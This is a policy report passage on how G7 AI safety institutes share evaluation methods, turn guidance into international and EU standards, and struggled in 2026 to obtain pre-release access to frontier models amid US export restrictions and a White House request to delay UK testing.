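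Britain's main practical contribution is Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. An evaluator uses it to send tasks to a model, give an agent tools, grade the answers and record what happened. Inspect comes with many public benchmarks. Its parts are interchangeable, so an evaluator can replace the model without changing the tasks or grader. Singapore offers similar software called Moonshot, and the Network used both in the pilot.

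Shared software would probably have prevented some of the pilot's trouble extracting answers. In the cybersecurity tests, UK AISI also suggested code to convert the models' different message formats into Inspect's standard one. But two institutes that both use Inspect can still choose different prompts, token limits and numbers of attempts, so they would have to exchange the complete configuration to repeat each other's tests.

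### Systems, disclosure and scarce resources

Members have also published papers on questions they left open in San Diego. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) deals with complete products. If a model that invents facts is part of a customer-service agent, the agent might invent a refund policy or pay the wrong refund. Evaluators should therefore use the product as customers do, with its real filters, memory and connections to other software, but in an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm. They should check the result and the steps the agent took to reach it. Singapore and South Korea have explored such set-ups in a bilateral exercise.

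Singapore acknowledges that results from such tests are hard to compare across deployments, which complicates regulatory interoperability. Testing a bank's chatbot in Osaka can reveal a lot about that chatbot but little about the same model in a hospital in Lyon. A general benchmark is easier to apply across settings but less informative about either deployment.

The Canadian institute argues for openness by default. At minimum, evaluators should disclose the purpose, the method, the model version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold three things from the public:

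- questions and answers that would help someone to build a weapon or attack a computer system;
- techniques that break a model's safeguards;
- enough of the test questions that developers can't train their models on the whole test.

Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more than the public version. A foreign regulator who sees only the public version may be unable to repeat the most important tests, so the value of this arrangement depends on whether the institutes exchange the unpublished material.

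France's INESIA wrote about evaluating AI systems with limited time, money and access. According to UK AISI's summary, it advises evaluators to ask first which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then to begin with light tests and go deeper only if something shows up. The EU's AI Office also helped write a study on how evaluations can inform regulators without becoming an excessive burden, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026).

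INESIA's advice is sensible for a single institute, but if several follow it, their results could be harder to compare. Institutes that inform different decisions will run different tests, and a small institute may stop after a light test that a large one would treat as a first step. A common minimum set of tests would help, but the Network still considers it an open question what evaluators with few resources should prioritise.

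### Comparable scores and acceptable risk

Scores from different countries can be compared more easily when a test has an objective result. In a hacking exercise, for example, the agent either finds the hidden text or doesn't. When graders have to decide whether an answer is acceptable, national law and personal judgement affect the score.

In the joint exercises, a French and an English grader read similar answers about how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, and only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Another prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada. In the agent exercise, participants debated whether it was unsafe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Clearer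 grading instructions could settle some of these cases, but they would not resolve differences in the law.

Even a purely factual score doesn't show how much harm a model would cause. To estimate that, a regulator needs a risk model, which is an account of how the measured ability could lead to damage. The regulator should look at the chance of at least one success in ten attempts if attackers can easily try again, but the success rate on the first attempt is more relevant if a failure would alert the victim. According to UK AISI, network members have not agreed on whether evaluations should use risk models.

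There is also no common pass mark for AI systems. Singapore suggests instead listing failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur, and comparing a system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person doing the same job. Institutes could share both approaches, though their governments might choose different lists and comparisons. The EU's code of practice leaves each developer to specify which systemic risks it considers acceptable, so companies can apply different limits even within one jurisdiction.

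Two regulators could apply the same limit to the same test report and still decide differently. Suppose both would restrict a model that solves more than 60% of a set of hacking tasks. An institute tests a model on 200 of the tasks and finds a success rate of 55%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 62%. A regulator that goes by the best estimate would allow the model, while one that requires the whole interval to be below the limit would restrict it. If the institute ran 2,000 tasks and again found 55%, the interval would shrink to about 53% to 57%, and both regulators would allow the model. They would still disagree if the larger test found a success rate of 59%.

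## From institute methods to international standards

The Network's joint guidance gives evaluators a common method for testing language models, but companies don't have to follow it and regulators don't have to accept the results. A formal standard would have more authority because national bodies vote on it, and laws and contracts can then refer to it.

There is no public record of an AI safety institute's test method becoming a formal standard. The closest cases come from related government bodies. NIST is preparing a documentation standard for an international committee, and the British government turned a voluntary code on AI security into a European standard.

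### The route from guidance to law

Suppose US CAISI wants its method for testing a model's hacking skills to become an international standard. This usually takes about three years from formal proposal to publication, plus the time to write the guidance. The durations below are rough.

| Step | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The institute publishes a draft method, collects comments and revises it | 6 to 18 months |
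| Proposal | A national standards body proposes a project, and the committee's member countries vote on whether to start it | 3 months |
| Committee drafts | Experts from several countries write the text and work through each other's comments | 1 to 2 years |
| National votes | Countries vote on a full draft, and sometimes again on the final text | 6 to 12 months |
| Publication | The standards organisation edits and releases the text | 1 to 2 months |
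| Citation | A legislature, regulator or public buyer refers to the standard | A few months to never |

US CAISI would lose control of the text of an ISO standard at the proposal stage. ISO accepts only one national body per country, so US CAISI would have to persuade the American body to propose the standard. Experts from other countries could then weaken the requirements on capability elicitation, or add tests that US CAISI doesn't use.

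A contract can make a standard binding by citing it. If a health service requires every company bidding for a chatbot contract to test its product under the standard, the winner has to comply even without legislation.

### Three standards organisations

| Committee or organisation | Who takes part | Work on AI | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies from around the world, with one vote each | International standards on terminology, management, testing and other subjects | None by itself |
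| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | National standards bodies in Europe | Standards that the European Commission requested for the AI Act | Presumption of compliance, once the Commission cites them |
| ETSI | Companies, governments and researchers; national bodies vote on European Standards | Security of AI systems | None so far |

SC 42 is the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. In August 2024 it had 39 participating countries and 26 observers (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*), but the EU has no seat of its own.

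European committees can adopt an SC 42 text, but they sometimes write their own. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes the first AI Act standard as "home-grown" and notes that it overtook a draft based on an ISO/IEC text. The European standard covers quality management, a subject close to that of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures in Europe, but the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of compliance.

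### How a harmonised standard works

The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks one or more of the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write a standard. It then compares the finished text with the law and its original request. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

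For example, a company in Milan might sell software that ranks job applicants and follow EN 18286, the new quality management standard, which corresponds to Article 17 of the AI Act. An inspector who still found the company's procedures inadequate would have to explain why the standard isn't enough. The presumption of conformity wouldn't extend to the software's training data or accuracy, which fall under other articles. A competitor in Lyon could ignore EN 18286, but it would have to prove its compliance with Article 17 another way.

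The presumption can also end. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

### The delay in Europe

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to develop the AI Act standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

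That autumn CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final national vote on a draft if an earlier vote, called the enquiry, was positive. Comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure "exceptional and temporary". EN 18286 seems to have had a final vote anyway, since the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one that closed on 11 June 2026.

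The organisations adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and the Commission's citation followed on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Almost three and a half years had passed since the first request. The other standards for high-risk systems were still in development that month:

| Standard | Subject | Progress |
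|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began in May 2026, eight months late; publication expected in January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry began in May 2026, 15 months late; publication expected in May 2027 |

When private committees fell behind on the standards, the European Union's legislature postponed the legal duties for high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" partly to the late standards.

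None of these standards was written for frontier models. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. It presents the code of practice as a comparable tool, but following the code doesn't create a presumption of compliance. There is therefore no harmonised standard for frontier models that the institutes can contribute to, although their methods could shape a future request for one.

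### The 2024 proposal for the institutes

Fort argued that the institutes were well placed to help write safety standards for frontier models. They have technical experts inside government, they already cooperate internationally, and they can bring together domestic companies and researchers. Fort proposed three routes and judged each on how fast it could respond to new technology, how legitimate other countries would find it and how much expertise it would have.

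| Route | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suitable standards | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration write standards together | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, shared testing methods | Joint guidance, but no thresholds or formal standard |
| The US and China negotiate, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response plans | No public sign of such talks |
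| Institutes advise their national bodies in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology, technical interfaces | Some progress, mostly through neighbouring agencies |

The routes can work together. A small group of institutes could agree on a testing method quickly and then submit it to SC 42, where a much wider group of countries would have a say. Fort also expected an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy the institutes' standards, especially if some members make them binding.

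Fort warned that most institutes, above all UK AISI, would need a broader mandate and more staff for this. UK AISI has grown since then, but it still concentrates on evaluation and research. US CAISI's duties do include standards, but it has been instructed to secure American dominance of them, which makes a joint project with China unlikely and could make even allies cautious.

### What the institutes and their neighbours contribute

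In the United States, another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, does most of the formal standards work. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) gives the laboratory the lead on standards, while US CAISI concentrates on evaluations and security practices. NIST contributes to more than a dozen SC 42 projects, including a series on AI testing with two parts on red teaming. It also provides the editor for a common data format for incident reports, which G7 governments could use for a shared core report.

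US CAISI mainly writes guidance that could become a basis for standards, such as NIST AI 800-2, which the Network drew on. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, on how to measure the extra ability a model gives its user. The Network's guidance leaves out these uplift studies, so the draft could help fill that gap if other institutes use it.

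AI agents are the newest area. In February, US CAISI began a programme with three parts: support for industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). Identity matters because an airline, for instance, needs to know whether an agent trying to cancel a ticket is acting for the passenger. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on this problem.

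In November NIST also published draft terminology for attacks on AI, especially agents. NIST intends it to inform other standards and is taking comments until 18 December. Agreeing on terms is a modest step, but two laboratories can't compare how well agents resist "prompt injection" if they count different attacks under that name.

NIST is also revising its own framework. On 9 December 2026 it published a draft of version 2.0, which replaces "AI" in the title with "SI", for super intelligence. Several standards refer to the first version, so their committees may have to revise them once NIST finishes the second.

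Japan AISI works closely with AIST, a national research institute whose staff include the chair of Japan's committee for SC 42. A presentation by Japan AISI (2025) lists aligning ISO/IEC standards with the institute's own among AIST's tasks. Japan AISI's methods could plausibly reach SC 42 through AIST, but it is hard to trace any text along that route. Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) appeared on 31 March, and an SC 42 project on the same subject, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, reached the drafting stage on 15 April. There is no public evidence that the committee used the guide.

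The Canadian institute's advice on what evaluators should disclose would suit a standard on test reports, but no SC 42 project is publicly linked to the advice.

The EU AI Office has far more power over a standard's legal effect than any other member of the Network. It supplies much of the expertise for the review that decides whether the European Commission cites a finished standard. The Commission told the Ombudsman that five of the Office's staff were also registered as observers in JTC 21. They can explain the law and warn the experts about problems, but they have no vote and don't draft the text.

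### One NIST draft on its way to SC 42

NIST's Zero Drafts project is the clearest example of how government guidance can reach an international standards committee. A "zero draft" is a nearly complete proposal that NIST writes with public input before the formal process begins. NIST hopes this will speed up the committee's work and bring in people who don't normally attend standards meetings.

The most advanced draft deals with documentation of AI models and datasets:

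1. In March 2025, NIST started the project and invited views on possible topics.
2. In September 2025, it published a detailed plan, NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), for documents that companies in the AI supply chain could exchange.
3. In July 2026, it released a full draft, now aimed at documents for the public. It contains templates and lists of the information that a company should or could include.
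4. Comments closed on 16 September 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST said the next revision might be the last.
5. NIST then plans to give the text to INCITS/AI, the committee led by the private sector that represents the United States in SC 42.

The public record stops before the fifth step. If INCITS/AI takes up the draft, SC 42's members would still have to approve a project. NIST expects the text to change during the formal process. Publication as a standard before 2029 would be fairly fast.

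A second zero draft, on testing, is closer to the institutes' work but was only an outline at the end of July 2026. NIST says it is meant to be a general framework and won't focus on specific test methods. Even if SC 42 adopts it, laboratories that want comparable scores would also need a more detailed standard or the Network's guidance.

### A British code that became a European standard

The UK has already taken one document through the whole process. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, published guidelines on secure AI development in November 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) used them to write a voluntary code and consulted on it in 2024. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* set out a plan to submit the code to ETSI with the NCSC's help. UK AISI is part of DSIT, but this wasn't its project.

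ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 (ETSI, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, 2025). National standards bodies then voted on a version with the higher status of European Standard, EN 304 223. ETSI published it that December, just over two years after the first guidelines. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reports that the UK will update its code to match.

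A company can therefore use one set of security practices for the British code and ETSI's European Standard. But Estonia's standards catalogue lists no EU law linked to ETSI's standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. JTC 21 is writing a separate cybersecurity standard to provide that presumption. Unless the two standards match closely, a developer could follow ETSI's and still have to adjust its practices for JTC 21's.

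This route was probably faster because the subject was more mature. The standard sets basic protections against known problems such as poisoned training data. Experts can agree on these protections more easily than on how to measure whether a model could run a cyberattack by itself.

### Slow standards and fast models

ISO usually reviews a standard every five years, but a frontier model can become outdated in months. In the institutes' 2025 hacking exercise, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt was enough for the models of the time. If a committee had written that limit into a standard, testers in 2028 might stop a stronger model far too early to measure what it could do.

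One solution is to standardise the procedure but not the numbers. For example, a standard could require testers to raise the token limit until the score stops improving, and to report the limit at which they stopped. This requirement should stay useful for longer than a fixed limit, although it gives laboratories more room to differ.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) argues that the institutes' expertise and funding could also speed up and improve the work of standards committees. Zero drafts are an attempt at this, but NIST took 16 months from the project's launch to produce its first full draft. The drafts may save time in committee, though nobody has tested them there yet.

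Codes of practice are faster to produce than formal standards. The EU published its code for general-purpose models in July 2025, before CEN and CENELEC had finished any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The Commission and industry can also update a code without a round of national votes. However, the EU code is written around one law, while an SC 42 standard could serve regulators in every G7 country. The sensible order is probably to try a method in guidance or a code first, then standardise the parts that remain useful after a few generations of models.

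### Company influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that "a few large companies" dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

The European Commission replied that CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on how they include small companies and civil society, and that the Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard. But it had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. Without these, outsiders can't tell how many seats large companies hold, and it is hard to see how the Commission could judge the balance itself. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency on 27 November 2026, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency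 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Large developers have an advantage in setting standards because they can pay staff to attend meetings for years and they know their own models best. Fort suggests that institutes could counter this advantage by advising national standards bodies, most of which lack deep expertise in AI. This is a good argument for giving institutes a budget for standards work, although their experts would still be a minority and would depend on developers for some of their information.

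### Value judgements in technical texts

Some decisions in standards are political even when they look technical. Suppose a committee writing a standard for software that ranks job applicants must decide how much more often the software may wrongly reject women than men. Statistical methods can measure the difference, but they can't determine whether two percentage points are acceptable. If the Commission cites the standard, the committee's decision gains legal effect without a vote in parliament.

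In its 2016 *James Elliott Construction* judgment, the EU's highest court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory cites this judgment to argue that the standards need the same openness as other EU law. The European Commission accepts that it must monitor standard-setting closely and check that a standard protects people as the law requires, but says it can't interfere in technical content that meets the legal requirements. This division of labour is reasonable for a standard on the strength of a bolt, but less so for one that sets an acceptable rate of unfair rejections, because the law gives no number to check that rate against.

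Fort recommends working on safety thresholds with like-minded countries because thresholds reflect values and appetite for risk. Standards committees could avoid much of this problem by standardising how to measure a risk and leaving elected governments to set the limit.

Someone must still set those limits. NIST's planned testing standard leaves requirements and objectives to each organisation, so the company rather than the committee makes that decision unless a regulator intervenes.

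## Access to models and exchange of findings

A shared test method is useful only to an institute that can access the model. Access is easy once a model is on sale. Before release, institutes in G7 countries outside the EU depend entirely on the developer's permission, and the EU's legal powers are of limited help. Most leading developers are American, so the US government also influences who gets access. It restricted foreign access to new American models twice between June and October 2026, and the second restriction targeted UK AISI.

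### Six steps of pre-deployment testing

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates a model before its release. Developers and institutes keep most of their agreements secret, so the table describes common practice rather than the terms of any one contract.

| Step | What happens | Commercial limits | Security limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The developer and institute settle which models the institute will see and when | The developer can refuse or offer only a short window | The developer's home government may object |
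| Secure access | Testers usually connect to the model remotely, sometimes to a version with fewer safeguards | Weights and training methods stay secret | Only named staff get accounts; the weights stay on the developer's computers |
| Tests | The institute measures dangerous capabilities and tries to break safeguards | The launch date limits the time | Some tasks need isolated computers and vetted experts |
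| Private feedback | The institute tells the developer about weaknesses | The developer decides whether to fix them or delay the launch | Working attacks go to very few people |
| Publication | The institute or developer publishes a summary | The developer may ask to remove trade secrets | The institute leaves out details that would help an attacker |
| Sharing with another government | The institute passes on some unpublished findings | The developer may have to consent | Secrecy rules limit who can receive them |

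Anthropic's Mythos model went through most of these steps in spring 2026. The company held it back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software, but gave access to a few users, including UK AISI. The institute found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to the law firm Wiggin. Two British ministers passed this finding on to businesses in an open letter of 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), and warned them to prepare. Businesses could act on the finding without seeing the model, but a Japanese regulator would have needed the tasks, settings and scores to judge whether the finding met Japan's criteria.

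If an institute privately reports a weakness to a developer and the developer fixes it, customers in every country get the safer model, even without any exchange between governments. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), UK AISI, the US government, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before its launch in June.

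The last step, passing findings to regulators in other jurisdictions, matters most for regulatory interoperability and is the one commercial interests are most likely to block. A developer might let Canadian researchers see an unflattering result but refuse to let them share it with the EU AI Office, which could use it in enforcement. An institute that shared it anyway would risk losing access to the developer's next model.

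### The 2024 UK–US memorandum

The United Kingdom and the United States signed the first agreement between two institutes on 1 April 2024. In the non-binding memorandum, they planned to develop common approaches to testing, run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model, and exchange information and staff. That August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to both companies.

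The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested how well Claude's safeguards worked. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together, so readers could compare two governments' findings on the same model, which is still rare.

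The public reports came too late to influence anyone else's decisions about the launches. The report on Claude appeared on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and the report on o1 appeared about two weeks after that model's full release. Any other government that wanted the findings earlier would have had to get them privately.

The American side of this arrangement has since grown. US CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and a spokesperson said the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These agreements give the US government early access to models from five large developers, but they don't give its allies any right to the same access.

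### The renewed UK–Canada partnership

The British and Canadian governments announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024, six months before Canada launched its institute. They renewed it on 13 October 2026 and published its terms in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Some of the terms are firmer than others:

| Subject | What the governments agreed |
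|---|---|
| Information | Regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods; Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting, where appropriate |
| Staff | To explore exchanges |
| Coordinated evaluations | To explore joint activities |
| Standards | To collaborate on interoperable standards and choose priorities for common international ones |

The term on standards is the most ambitious, because its stated purpose is to "enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. A company would save considerable work if it could show one set of security practices in both countries. But the governments have not yet agreed to recognise any particular practice, and neither country has a frontier-model statute under which a company would need that recognition.

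Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members already have secure systems and rules for handling secrets, so it is a sensible way to send details of a dangerous attack, but Japan, France, Germany and Italy are not members. Intelligence partners also normally need the sender's permission before they pass a report on, so an official in Ottawa who learned of a serious weakness might be unable to show the evidence to a regulator, let alone to the AI Office.

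The partnership also doesn't secure access to any model. To run a coordinated evaluation of an unreleased American model, the two institutes would still need its developer's agreement, and the events of the preceding four months had shown that this agreement might not be enough.

### The June restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the general public, and Mythos was mostly restricted to vetted organisations, according to DW. The two had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable had more safeguards.

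Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order applied even to the company's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The administration feared that hostile actors would get around Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. An American company had told officials that researchers had found a way to do this, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department cited the danger that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would benefit.

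Anthropic objected that the technique it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Just Security pointed out that the US government had not published the order, so outsiders can't easily judge who was right.

The legal basis was also new. The Commerce Department had advised for years that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

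For the institutes, the most worrying feature of the ban was its scope. UK AISI had just helped test Fable's safeguards, but a ban on access by "any foreign person worldwide" would, as worded, include British government testers. No public account mentions an exemption for them.

### The "trusted partners" scheme at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was in force. On the first evening, several delegations asked US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about a scheme that would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners". Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomatic sources, one of whom said the partners could be countries or companies. A White House official would confirm only that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Nightly's *Donald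 Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to The National (2026), European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that shared access was in the "mutual interest" of Europe and the United States because their financial systems are connected. A European bank that can't use the best model to find flaws in its software also endangers the American banks it deals with. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum to help set global standards for testing models, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

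The formal results were modest. In their statement on growth, the G7 leaders asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. They didn't mention trusted partners. French President Emmanuel Macron went further at his closing press conference, saying the leaders had agreed to build a platform on which democracies would set common standards (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron, 2026). Ministers were to finalise it in September. But none of the nine leaders' statements he listed was about frontier AI.

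The phrase "trusted partners" entered American practice on 26 June, nine days after the summit, when Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The known beneficiaries were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). No allied government is publicly known to have been among them.

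On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the whole order, so allies no longer needed an exemption. Foreign organisations might then get Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme, which the company planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The European Commission was still seeking access on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). There is no public sign that the G7 scheme took effect. Canada's AI minister convened like-minded ministers on 18 September, but the Cabinet Office doesn't connect that meeting with the scheme. Within a week, the British had a new access problem.

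### The September request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

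A senior administration official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The policy makes some sense, because if a model can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, the first government to test it can repair its own computers before anyone else knows about the flaws. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so a delay that protects American systems could leave British ones exposed for longer.

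It is also unclear how consistently the United States had applied the policy. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI and made it available only to American organisations. It was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Yet UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This fits the stated policy only if American officials had already finished reviewing Astra, or if the White House made its request later.

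The British government stayed calm in public. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them, and the Cabinet Office emphasised that UK AISI still worked closely with Anthropic. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that AI minister Kanishka Narayan had lobbied Washington in private and that the White House had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph report and describes the reversal as covering unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

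Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption in access at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It was probably longer for Anthropic's models, since the company had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that the White House and the two companies did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reversal. No one has published the terms of the reversal, so it is hard to tell whether the United States still expects to test each model first.

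The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan promised in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), to "legislate wherever necessary" and to give UK AISI a significant role in technical standards. Butcher reports that the government also planned to amend a cybersecurity bill so that operators of critical infrastructure would have to report more AI-related breaches. Those changes would not help UK AISI obtain a model. The governing Labour Party had promised "binding regulation" of the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, and in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie urges Burnham to deliver it.

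### Goodwill and the home government

UK AISI can access a model only if the developer is willing and the US government does not object, and neither is obliged to agree. A US objection can easily override a developer's willingness. The White House cited no law when it made its September request, but Anthropic appears to have complied.

The company had good reasons to do so. It had lost worldwide sales of its newest models for 18 days in June, and the Commerce Department could restrict them again. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the sale. At the end of June, Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities review its frontier models before release. OpenAI accepted a limited release of its own that month at the government's request, though Altman told employees it was "not our preferred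 long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The American review is formally voluntary. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for developers to share models with the government 30 days before wider release, and rules out turning this into a licensing regime. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), officials met technology companies in August to finalise a review process. The process would cover only "closed" models, which developers keep under their own control, and it was unclear whether the White House would ever publish the details.

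A foreign institute's results could be less useful if it has to test a model second. Suppose a developer shares a model 30 days before launch and US CAISI's review takes the first 24. UK AISI would then have six days for standard tests that take three weeks. It could run a shorter set of tests, but the results would be hard to compare with US CAISI's. Or it could finish after the launch, when the developer may have changed the model and its safeguards. If both institutes started on the first day, they could run the same tasks, compare results and still send their feedback before the launch.

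Security is a better argument for limiting the number of testers than for excluding close allies, because each additional account gives spies another way to reach the model. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies couldn't stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. But his warning was about the companies' own defences, which excluding British testers would not improve. Remote testing also doesn't require a copy of the weights to leave the developer's computers.

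The quick reversal suggests that the United States and its companies gain something from British testing. UK AISI has several times US CAISI's budget, and its staff find flaws that developers want to know about. This gives Britain some bargaining power, though using it took a minister's personal lobbying. INESIA, Japan AISI and the Canadian institute have less to offer, and the public accounts of the reversal concern only Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that even UK AISI can no longer count on its privileged access.

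Institutes can avoid the access problem by working on models whose weights anyone can download. The Network's early joint exercises used several of these, including Llama and Gemma. Testing open models is a good way to develop common methods, but it cannot show whether the newest closed model is dangerous.

### Powers to compel access

Unlike UK AISI, the EU has a legal right to demand information and test a model. The European Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office.

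| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary agreements | AI Act |
| Information | The developer chooses what to provide | The Commission can require documents and other information |
| Evaluation | Only if the developer agrees | Allowed if the information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Technical access | As agreed | The Commission can demand access through a remote interface or other technical means, including source code |
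| Refusal | No penalty | The Commission can fine the developer |
| After the test | Feedback and advice | The Commission can require risk reduction, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026, too late for the June dispute. They also work best after release, because the Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. If a developer offers a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Commission has a weak basis for demanding access. This may explain why, although its spokesperson said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", the Commission was negotiating for access to Mythos in July like everyone else.

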